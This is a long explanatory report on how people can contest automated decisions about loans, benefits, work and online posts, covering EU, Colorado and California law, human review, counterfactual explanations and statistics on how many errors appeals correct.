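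It is unclear when this right takes effect, and an affected person would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, explains that the obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so one could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

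People affected by older systems may have to wait longer. Orrick notes that systems already on the market by that date will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, while those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the exemption for older systems extends to Article 86, as the act's wording suggests, a lender could keep using an unmodified scoring system without owing borrowers an explanation under that article, and they would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

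The Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people who work through digital platforms. It covers employees and the self-employed, and it applies when an automated system makes a decision or supports one. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect, and must provide a contact person to discuss it with.

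A worker can also ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is no longer possible, offer adequate compensation. Most other correction rights provide no remedy when a correction comes too late.

The directive also requires platforms to oversee their systems and evaluate the effects of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If this shows that decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including, "if appropriate", modifying the system or ceasing to use it. The duty to make changes arises from the platform's own oversight, so a worker who wins a review does not automatically get the system changed. But a platform that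 kept correcting the same error on request would struggle to explain why its evaluation had missed the pattern.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, and drivers generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company, so those in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for their new rights.

### Credit files, Colorado and California

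In the United States, a borrower who is refused a loan has a fairly strong claim to have her credit file corrected. A lender that turns her down because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute its contents. The bureau then has thirty days to investigate, or up to forty-five if she sends more information during that time. If the investigation does not resolve the dispute, she can add a short statement of her side to the file. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles her to the specific reasons for the refusal.

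She can also sue a bureau that breaks these rules. Most of the newer American laws on automated decisions don't give people that right. Federal credit law, however, does not require the lender to reconsider her loan application.

Colorado's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, would add that second look. It covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The act applies even if the system doesn't make the decision itself, as long as its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants.

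When such a decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must also tell the person how to find out more, correct her data and ask for a human to reconsider. She can correct false facts, but the act does not require the deployer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the borrower proved that she had repaid her debt, the lender would have to correct the entry. If she accepted the entry but thought it counted too heavily in her score, she would have to raise that in the human review, which the deployer must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

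The act has wide exceptions. It excludes content moderation and a range of fraud-prevention activities. It treats insurers as already complying in their insurance business if a separate state law on algorithms covers them, and it exempts most decisions by health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law. In employment, it covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. It would probably not help a Colorado driver whom Uber treated as an independent contractor and suspended for suspected fraud.

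How useful these rights are depends partly on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) published a first draft in August. It would require deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and to disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal. One example in the draft is a notice that names a felony conviction from three years earlier. Arroyo would at least have known from such a notice what she had to disprove. A deployer that could not explain how the system had used someone's data would be breaking the law. The draft also proposed factors for judging whether review is commercially reasonable. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, it presumed that review is required after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

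The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page invited comments on the draft rules until 26 October. The department revised the draft on 6 October but kept the starting date of 1 January.

However, nobody will be able to enforce the new rights on that date. In April 2026 the AI company xAI was challenging Colorado's earlier AI law, which the new act replaces. The Justice Department moved to join the case, alleging that the earlier law's rules on discrimination violated the US Constitution. The state agreed not to enforce the earlier law while the case continued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) extends the pause to any replacement passed in the same legislative session. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) confirms that this includes the new act, SB 26-189.

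Under the order, xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs no later than 14 days after the court rules on that request. On a plain reading, the attorney general will not be able to act on those violations even after the pause ends. This limit matters more than it would under the credit laws, because only the attorney general can enforce the act, and it gives affected people no new right to sue.

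Enforcement may be light after that too, so a deployer that ignores a single borrower's request runs little risk. Until 2030, a company will usually get sixty days to fix a violation before the attorney general can take it to court, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the act in its first budget year, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

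California's rules start on the same day as Colorado's but have a narrower trigger, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, and they cover larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal information. They leave out insurance and public benefits, which Colorado covers. In California, people can ask for the system's parameters, its output about them and how the business used that output.

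Where California's rules do apply, they are more generous in one respect. A business must either let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn it. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions systems that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. An opt-out can prevent an error that an appeal would only correct later, provided the person reads the notice and suspects beforehand that the system may make a mistake about her.

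### When a person signs the decision

The most important limit on these rights is the word "solely". If the lender's system recommends a refusal and a clerk clicks "confirm", the lender can say that a person made the decision and that neither Article 22 nor California's rules apply.

EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement has to be meaningful and "not a token review", and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision. UK law uses a similar test of "meaningful human involvement", and directs organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. California requires the human to understand what the system's output means and how to use it, to weigh it together with any other relevant information, and to be free to decide differently as a result.

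A clerk who clicks "confirm" without reading anything fails all these tests, but the borrower cannot see what the clerk did. She receives a letter with a name at the bottom, and only the lender knows how long its author spent on her file. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of British and Portuguese drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. To establish this, the drivers had to sue Uber and then appeal after losing at first.

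Colorado's act, Article 86 of the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive also apply to decisions that a system only supports, which avoids much of the argument over whether a human really made the decision. The SCHUFA ruling has a similar effect for credit scores. Under such laws, a borrower seeking an explanation does not first have to prove that the clerk simply approved the system's output.

Colorado also defines the human review that should follow a complaint. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision and be trained to conduct the review. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and not "default to the system output". She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. For the borrower, the primary evidence would be the receipt, not just the credit file that contradicts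 it.

The August draft rules went further. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they required the reviewer, where feasible, to be independent of the original decision-maker and not that person's subordinate, and to conduct the review without the system's help. A legal definition cannot establish whether reviewers who meet these standards overturn wrong decisions, because that depends on procedure and behaviour.

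### How much should the law demand?

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, that Colorado has gone too far. Under the October draft, a system's output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even if an expert reached her conclusion independently and agreed with an accurate system because both were right, and a company would then have less reason to pay for her judgment.

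He is right that agreement alone does not show influence. But the company can rebut the presumption with records of independent review, and it is the only party likely to have them. Without the presumption, the borrower would have to prove how the clerk reached the decision. A rule that covers only fully automated decisions also creates a bad incentive, because the cheapest way for a company to avoid its duties is to hire someone to approve the system's decisions without reviewing them.

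Crenshaw also wants Colorado to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by humans, such as income limits, arguing that they exercise no discretion. But the unauthorised limits that kept cancer patients in Colorado off Medicaid were fixed rules of this kind. A tool can apply such a rule consistently and still be wrong about everyone the rule covers.

Crenshaw's objection to tracing data is stronger. The draft would require a deployer to name every source of the personal data it used, including its suppliers' sources. A deployer that did not hold the data itself would have fifteen days to give the person a list of every third party that did. A company with many suppliers may not know all of this. Crenshaw would prefer that deployers disclose categories such as "public records", or at most the supplier they dealt with directly.

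Catherine Taylor had to find the particular companies that were circulating another woman's criminal charge, so knowing only the category of source would have been useless to her. Naming the direct supplier would give an applicant a place to start, but she would still have to follow the chain from one company to the next, as Taylor did. The choice is whether the applicant or the deployer should do that work, and only the deployer can require suppliers to record their sources as a condition of buying from them.

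The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, have urged the state to adopt stronger rules. EPIC also testified at the hearing in October. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people need reasons specific enough to challenge. A job applicant who is told only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to check. If the notice said that the system had found four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she could dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for a record, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker considered.

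Such detailed reasons can reveal something about how a system works. Crenshaw warns that if companies had to disclose people's scores, competitors could reconstruct their models and fraudsters could learn to evade them. This risk is more plausible for fraud detection than for a loan refusal, where the applicant is trying to prove that she repaid a debt. Under the EU court's solution in the Dun & Bradstreet case, a regulator or judge can examine the alleged secret and decide which situation applies, rather than taking the company's word for it. This adds delay and requires a regulator with enough staff to do the work.

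The statute requires a trained human reviewer who has the authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. Crenshaw writes that it requires only the training and the authority. If that were so, a lender could comply by letting a trained employee reverse refusals while showing them only the system's score.

The chamber also complains that Colorado has not published a quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. The request for an estimate is reasonable, since a small charity that screens tenants has to comply, just as a bank does. A useful estimate would also have to count the losses from wrong refusals, which are harder to find in a company's accounts because the people it refused have already borne them.

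## What must an appeal procedure contain to be able to change a decision?

A right to contest a decision usually doesn't specify how the appeal should work. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that somebody has to choose what people may challenge and what kind of review they get. If the government doesn't choose, the organisation making the decisions does, so a lender may design the appeals against its own refusals. Settings differ too much for one process to suit them all, but every appeal has to bring evidence of an error to somebody who can correct the result, and the evidence needed depends on the kind of error.

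### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | Evidence that would show it | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The file lists a repaid debt as unpaid | A receipt | The entry in the file |
| Wrong person | The file contains a namesake's criminal charge | A birth date, address or identity number that doesn't match | The link between the record and the person |
| Wrong inference | True facts lead the model to a false conclusion | A relevant fact that the model didn't use | The conclusion about this person |
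| Wrong rule | The system applies an income limit that no law authorises | The law or policy, compared with the rule in the software | The rule, and the decisions that followed from it |

A record that belongs to someone with the same name needs a different check from other false entries. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats it as just another false entry. If ChoicePoint had asked its source whether Catherine Taylor had faced a drug charge, the source could truthfully have said yes. Only comparing addresses, birth dates or Social Security numbers would have shown that the charge belonged to another woman.

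The affected person may not be able to tell what kind of error led to the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system overstates her debt-to-income ratio. The bank may hold outdated figures for her, or its software may calculate the ratio with the wrong formula. Aisha sees the same refusal either way, but a wrong formula affects every applicant, so the reviewer should find out which error occurred before closing the case.

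Errors of inference are harder to prove because every fact on file may be true. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. To argue this, he has to know his diagnosis and understand how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

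A person's own documents seldom show that a rule is wrong. A cancer patient in Colorado could have proved her exact income and still lost Medicaid, because the income limit applied to her was wrong. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a report of recommendations from a workshop on automated government decisions, therefore proposes letting people argue from the legal standard. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", people should be able to show that necessity with evidence beyond the factors the software considers.

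### Notice and reasons

Before people can appeal, they must be told that a decision was made and that an AI system contributed to it. Otherwise, a borrower may assume that a loan officer weighed her whole situation, and may never ask what data the lender used. The notice must also explain how to appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) lists what a claimant needs to know, including what further evidence would help, what the deadlines are and how to start. It suggests that agencies could use AI to answer such questions, although the line between information and legal advice is unclear.

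The borrower also needs to know why the lender refused her application. If the lender gives only a general description of its scoring, she has to guess what went wrong, and might send payslips to a reviewer who needed a receipt. The reasons must be the real ones. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warns against justifications that an agency writes afterwards to discourage appeals. Officials can write such justifications as easily as software can generate them, and an official's actual thinking is hard to check.

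A good log makes a software decision easier to check. In their framework for contestable AI, Kars Alfrink and colleagues call for a record of the model, the inputs and the decision rules as they stood at the time of the decision, so that somebody can reproduce the result later.

### The smallest change that flips the result

A popular way to give reasons is a *counterfactual explanation*, which tells a person how her data would have had to differ for the system to reach another result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed looking for the smallest such change. The affected person does not need to understand the model, and the company does not have to disclose its inner workings. The search solves this problem:

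$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the person's recorded data, $x'$ is an altered version, $f_w$ is the trained model with its weights $w$ held fixed, and $y'$ is the result she wanted. The first term is zero when the altered data produce that result. The second term, $d$, measures how far the altered data are from the original. A computer looks for the $x'$ that makes the sum smallest, then raises $\lambda$, which gives the first term more weight, and searches again until the result is close enough to $y'$.

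For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggested:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

This measure divides the change to each item $k$ in the data by the item's median absolute deviation, which reflects how much that item typically varies between people, and then adds up the results. A change of 1,000 euros therefore counts for less in an item that varies widely. The measure also favours changing a few items rather than many, which keeps the explanation short.

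Suppose the lender grants loans at a score of 600 or above. The refused borrower's true record would earn her 650, but her file wrongly records the old debt as a default (a failure to repay). This error lowers her score by 80 points, to 570.

The borrower would get the loan if the default were removed. She would also get it if she owed 3,000 euros less on her credit card, assuming each 1,000 euros is worth ten points. If the median absolute deviation for card debt is 2,000 euros, that change has a distance of 1.5. The formula gives no usable distance for the default, because most people have none, so the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Somebody has to choose the distance. If they choose 1, the explanation will mention the default and the borrower will spot the mistake, but if they choose 2, it will mention only her credit card.

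Even an explanation that mentions the default can lead to the wrong remedy. Recourse advice based on it would be to "clear the default", although the borrower has nothing left to pay. Once the bureau corrects the entry and the system is run again, she scores 650 and gets the loan without having to change anything herself. If she had followed the advice about her credit card, she would have reached exactly 600 and got the loan, but the false default would still be on file, where the next lender could see it.

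According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse is meant to turn an applicant who would not repay a loan into one who would. A person contesting a refusal claims that she was already someone who would repay. Huang and Grote add that someone seeking recourse accepts that the refusal was justified, whereas contesting it puts her in conflict with the lender, which may prefer that she doesn't discover its mistake.

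The two purposes also call for different counterfactuals. Recourse requires one based on something a person can change, such as her savings, while exposing discrimination usually requires one that includes something she can't, such as her race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. Some of the counterfactuals they generated for Black students included a change of race, which showed that race affected those students' predictions. A counterfactual that leaves race out doesn't show that race had no effect, because changing race might also have altered the prediction.

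### What an explanation can prove

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods cannot provide the second kind. They consider a lender's decision incorrect by the lender's own standards if the lender would have decided differently had it known the applicant's true data and her true probability of repaying. In practice the lender has only recorded data and an estimate of that probability, and either may be wrong.

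Three methods can help explain why an applicant was refused a loan. A counterfactual may show that an almost identical applicant would have got it. LIME, which approximates the model near one person's data with a simple linear formula, may suggest that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. Anchors, which searches for a set of conditions under which the result hardly ever changes, may show that the system refuses people whose characteristics ought to qualify them for a loan.

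Any of these would make an applicant suspicious, and she might be right that the system should not work that way. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if she is right, she has shown only that the system makes an error somewhere among cases similar to hers. The error may be that it would accept an almost identical applicant it should refuse, while its refusal of her was correct. LIME shows even less, because the model's estimate can be off without affecting any decision. Since most models make errors somewhere, a nearby error is weak evidence about her own case.

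They think three kinds of evidence should overturn a decision. The first is proof that the recorded data are false and that the true data would have changed the result. The second is a relevant fact that the system did not consider. The third is disagreement about the person among models that are equally accurate overall. This can happen because developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from.

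Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 40 would grant an applicant a loan while 60 would refuse. The 60 are wrong if she should get the loan, and the 40 are wrong if she shouldn't, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. This is a good reason to have a person examine her case, but a weaker reason to grant the loan, since the 60 may be right.

The calculation also assumes that the data are accurate. In the refused borrower's case, all 100 models would use the same false record of a default and might all refuse her. Their agreement would make a mistaken refusal look like an easy decision.

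Both papers suggest letting people ask the system questions. The borrower could ask what would have happened without the default. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was rejected for low-skilled jobs, which led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. With such a system, he could have asked whether a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his condition explained the result and had little bearing on the work.

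One query may not be enough to reveal discrimination. A hiring system might reject a Black woman who would have got an interview as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. With ten characteristics that each have two possible values, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test. But unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information, so Huang and Grote accept a limit and propose that case workers help people choose their queries. *Designing for Contestation* is more cautious and argues that letting affected people interact with the system themselves may be inappropriate for some decisions.

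None of this is necessary to find a false entry. Huang and Grote conclude that it would be easier and more reliable for the bank to show Aisha her record, ask whether it is right, and run the application again if it isn't.

### The file and the evidence

An appeal should therefore give the borrower the data the lender used when it refused her. A new copy of her credit file may not be enough, because the bureau could have changed it since. If the lender withholds the data, she, like Carmen Arroyo, will be trying to dispute a record without knowing what it contains.

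She then needs a way to send her receipt. A form that only lets people correct existing entries would be enough for her but not for Yaojun, whose diagnosis was never one of the model's inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who has handwritten notes, early drafts and a version history of her essay. A system that processed only the finished essay may have reached a reasonable conclusion from it and still be wrong.

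Decisions that make the best use of such extra evidence provably contain, on average, no more errors than decisions that ignore it, but real reviewers may not use it that well. Nobody has a tested formula for how much a version history should count, so the student has to persuade someone that it matters.

In interviews for *Balancing automation and discretion* (2026), participants wanted a dialogue before a decision, so that it would take account of their circumstances, and another afterwards to help them appeal. The 43 participants had used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity document and apply for social housing, while a hidden person simulated parts of the system. Some dealt with AI alone, while others had a human supervising the AI or making the decision with its advice. There were no statistically significant differences between these groups, though with so few participants the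 study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Practical obstacles can also defeat a good case. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for rating how contestable a system is. Systems score higher for offering translation, assistance, fee waivers, a fixed time for resolving disputes, and protection against retaliation, which an employee would need before contesting her employer's decision.

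The scale has eight headings, including explainability, traceability and ease of contestation, but none is the reviewer's power to reverse a decision. An organisation might therefore score well even if its reviewers could not change a decision, although the paper's formal definition of contestability requires that a challenge can succeed.

### A reviewer who can disagree

An appeal cannot change a decision unless the reviewer has the power to reverse it, even if every earlier step is followed. Wachter and colleagues describe four ways of reaching a new decision. A person can decide without the system or take its assessment into account. The system can also decide again, either after a person has checked the data or with nobody involved.

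Once the default is gone, rerunning the system is enough for the borrower. It would not help Yaojun, because the model would produce the same result from the same facts. If the error is in the rule, a rerun may even do harm, since an identical second result can look like confirmation of the first. These cases need a person who can overrule the system. In the EU, however, a decision made by a person no longer rests solely on automation, so the safeguards of Article 22 may not cover it.

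A reviewer with the power to overrule a system may not use that power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1999 aviation research by Skitka and colleagues in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when they had automation to rely on. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, which is more worrying for appeals.

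*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) suggests that a system's findings can strongly affect what reviewers report. Its five reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements for mistakes, including scenes that showed the product wrongly. When they could see an AI system's findings on screen, a majority of each advertisement's reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. On the same 60 advertisements, reviewers who could not see the findings marked it wrong in an average of 26%. One reviewer who judged the same advertisements both ways marked it wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them. Reviewers who spent longer without the findings still marked far fewer scenes.

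The percentages alone don't show whether the reviewers deferred to the AI or whether it pointed out defects they would otherwise have missed. The AI in this study flagged possible mistakes, but in an appeal the system's output is the possible mistake, so a reviewer who deferred to it would leave any error uncorrected.

People do not always defer to an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, reports an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In other studies in the review, people often overrode AI recommendations. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores.

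Overruling a system does not always improve the decision. In 2019 Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Man and machine*, those who saw the score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports instead that the score did not improve accuracy and sometimes widened racial disparities. The review also mentions a group of judges who did better than an algorithm, apparently by using details of the case that it did not have.

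Most of this research concerns first decisions. A reviewer hearing an appeal has an advantage over the people in those studies, because the affected person has given her a specific reason to think the system is wrong. She will probably make better use of that reason if she reads the receipt before seeing the score.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends ensuring that reviewers know they may overrule the system and training them on cases it got wrong. They also need to see how confident the system was and what its limits are. Overruling it should not damage their careers, as it can when managers judge staff by the number of cases they close. According to Digital Government Hub's summary of *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on human oversight of AI in public benefits, agencies must also give this work adequate resources. A lender could test its reviewers by mixing a few cases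 with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch.

### The answer, the remedy and the other recipients

The reviewer should record the evidence she considered, any error she found and anything she changed. Without that record, a borrower whose appeal fails has little to show an ombudsman or a court. The lender also loses the chance to notice patterns, such as six successful appeals that all concerned the same creditor.

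*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a similar danger in a hazard analysis of Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers' decisions on benefits. In one hypothetical scenario, a caseworker approves a mistaken recommendation and an eligible person goes without benefits. In another, the agency does not learn from the complaints as a whole, so nobody requests a change and the designer never corrects the model.

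The remedy has to undo the effect of the error as far as possible. For the borrower, this means a new decision at 650, on the terms she would have got the first time. If interest rates have risen since, a loan at the new rate would make her pay more because of somebody else's mistake. An apology alone would leave the original decision in place, just as a report would. When it is too late for a new decision to help, as with a job that has gone to someone else, compensation may be the only remedy left.

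The correction also has to reach everyone who holds the false entry, starting with its source. If the bureau deletes the default but the earlier creditor reports it again in its next data feed, the borrower's score will fall back to 570. Other companies may still have copies, as Catherine Taylor discovered. The supplier of the false data is best placed to send out the correction, but only if it has kept a list of recipients. Otherwise the borrower may have to prove the same repayment to each lender that refuses her.

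### Preparing a system for disputes

Alfrink and colleagues treat the appeal as one part of a larger design. Their framework draws on a systematic review of research published between 2016 and 2021. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a later design project, summarises the framework as five system features and six development practices.

The first feature is built-in safeguards. For example, a second system outside the organisation could check each decision and refer the case to a person if the results differ. The other four features are interactive control over decisions, explanations, human review on request, and tools that let affected people and outsiders examine the system as a whole. Interactive control is mainly for the staff who use the system, but it can also let affected people add information about their circumstances.

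The framework's development practices begin before the system is built, when developers assess the harm it might do and set limits on it. They then invite the people it will affect to argue over how it should represent them. They check its quality during development and again after release, when appeals can show them what to improve. They also train the people who use the system and open it to oversight by third parties. The framework is based on a small number of academic papers, and many of their proposals had not been tested in practice.

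*Contestable Camera Cars* cites Sarra's argument that a "human in the loop" is not enough unless the affected person and those controlling the system can exchange arguments. A reviewer who reads the receipt and sends back a one-line refusal has intervened, but the borrower still doesn't know why the receipt didn't change the decision.

Huang and Grote prefer a narrower idea of contestability, limited to information that a person can use to challenge a decision about herself. They leave experts to show that a system is reliable enough to use on a whole population. This keeps the affected person's task manageable, but the division is unclear for a wrong rule, which affects both individual decisions and the whole population. Colorado's patients received individual refusals based on unauthorised limits that applied to everyone.

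Some of the experts interviewed about public-sector AI in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) knew appeals and redress well but had not come across "contestability", the concept used in this design research. *Contestability on the Margins* (2024) studied how marginalised communities deal with refusals of housing assistance when no algorithm is involved, to learn what an appeal against an algorithmic decision would need.

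Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, designed an interface for social counsellors, whose clients may need help contesting an agency's decision. They used a system for detecting welfare fraud as their example. They first studied what information counsellors needed and drew up requirements for the interface, then built and evaluated a rough version and a more finished one.

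The counsellors prioritised tools for exploring the model's predictions and information about the procedure. They wanted short, easily understood explanations that took account of how a client might feel on reading them. Asking questions in conversation made it easier to pursue what each case required. Schmude and colleagues also found that human intervention remained crucial.

In the study, which evaluated an interface, explanations helped counsellors find possible grounds for contesting a decision and discuss them with clients. This suggests a realistic use for explanations, but the study did not establish that more clients would win their appeals. An explanation that mentions a default may not prove anything by itself, but a counsellor who reads it knows to ask whether the client has a receipt.

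## How many errors do appeals correct in practice?

Organisations often publish the share of appeals that succeed, but this doesn't measure how well they correct errors. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly refused applicants, 10% appeal, as do 2% of those correctly refused. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they see and 5% of the correct ones. In total, 89 of the 280 appeals succeed, or 32%, but only 80 of the 1,000 wrong refusals are corrected, or 8%.

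| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appealed | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Reversed | 80 | 9 | 89 |

About 32% of appeals succeed, but the lender has corrected only 8% of its errors. Even if reviewers had decided every appeal correctly, that figure would have been only 10%, because 900 of the wrongly refused applicants never appealed.

Calculating the 8% requires knowing how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong, and organisations seldom recheck those. Outsiders can still calculate a minimum error rate from successful appeals. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) imagine a platform that promises to get no more than 3% of its removals wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. The platform has broken its promise unless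 more than 36% of those reversals were mistakes. This holds whoever appealed, because any errors among the other removals would only add to the total.

The same method would estimate the lender's minimum error rate at under 1%, although the true rate is 10%. A low number of successful appeals is therefore no evidence that decisions are accurate. The method also counts only reversals made on the original evidence, so it would leave out a borrower who won an appeal by sending in a new receipt.

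### Refused treatment

Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities. Nearly all members need their insurer's advance approval for some services, such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

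Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all their refusals, and some 3.6 million refusals went unappealed. Appeals corrected fewer than one error in eight if the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, and nearly every error if the unappealed refusals were all correct. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but the published figures do not narrow the range.

A reversal also does not prove that the insurer misjudged the original request. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. An appeal that supplies them corrects the result, but the patient may have waited longer for care.

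KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports 2025 figures from the largest insurers. Their Medicare Advantage plans refused 12% of non-urgent prior authorization requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The corresponding figures were 14% and 47% for private Medicaid plans, and 18% and 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

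The newer Medicare Advantage analysis leaves out smaller insurers and weights the results by membership, so the drop from 81% to 67% does not show that appeals became less successful. Insurers also did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reported a success rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, and KFF thinks technology helps explain why the typical answer now takes about a day. But the figures combine refusals by software with refusals by people. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or refuse using such technology.

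### Posts and accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision about a post or account, first by complaining to the platform and then by going to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures, and platforms have reversed 30% of them.

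In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the blogger Maynard added up figures from the reports that very large platforms published for the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, or 39%. The rate was 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without disclosing any outcomes.

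These percentages describe complaints, and a platform makes many more decisions than it receives complaints. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that TikTok took 258.7 million actions on its own initiative under its rules in the same six months. TikTok reversed roughly 7.1 million decisions, equal to about 2.8% of that number. The comparison is rough, because some complaints concerned earlier decisions or posts that TikTok had declined to remove. TikTok also recorded only 169.2 million such actions in the EU's public database, and using that total would raise the figure to 4.2%.

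TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, meaning that about 2.4% of the posts it removed should have stayed up. The higher reversal rate of 2.8% does not necessarily contradict this, because the reversals and removals come from different sets of decisions. Agarwal and colleagues' method works only when both come from the same set, so it cannot be applied to these figures.

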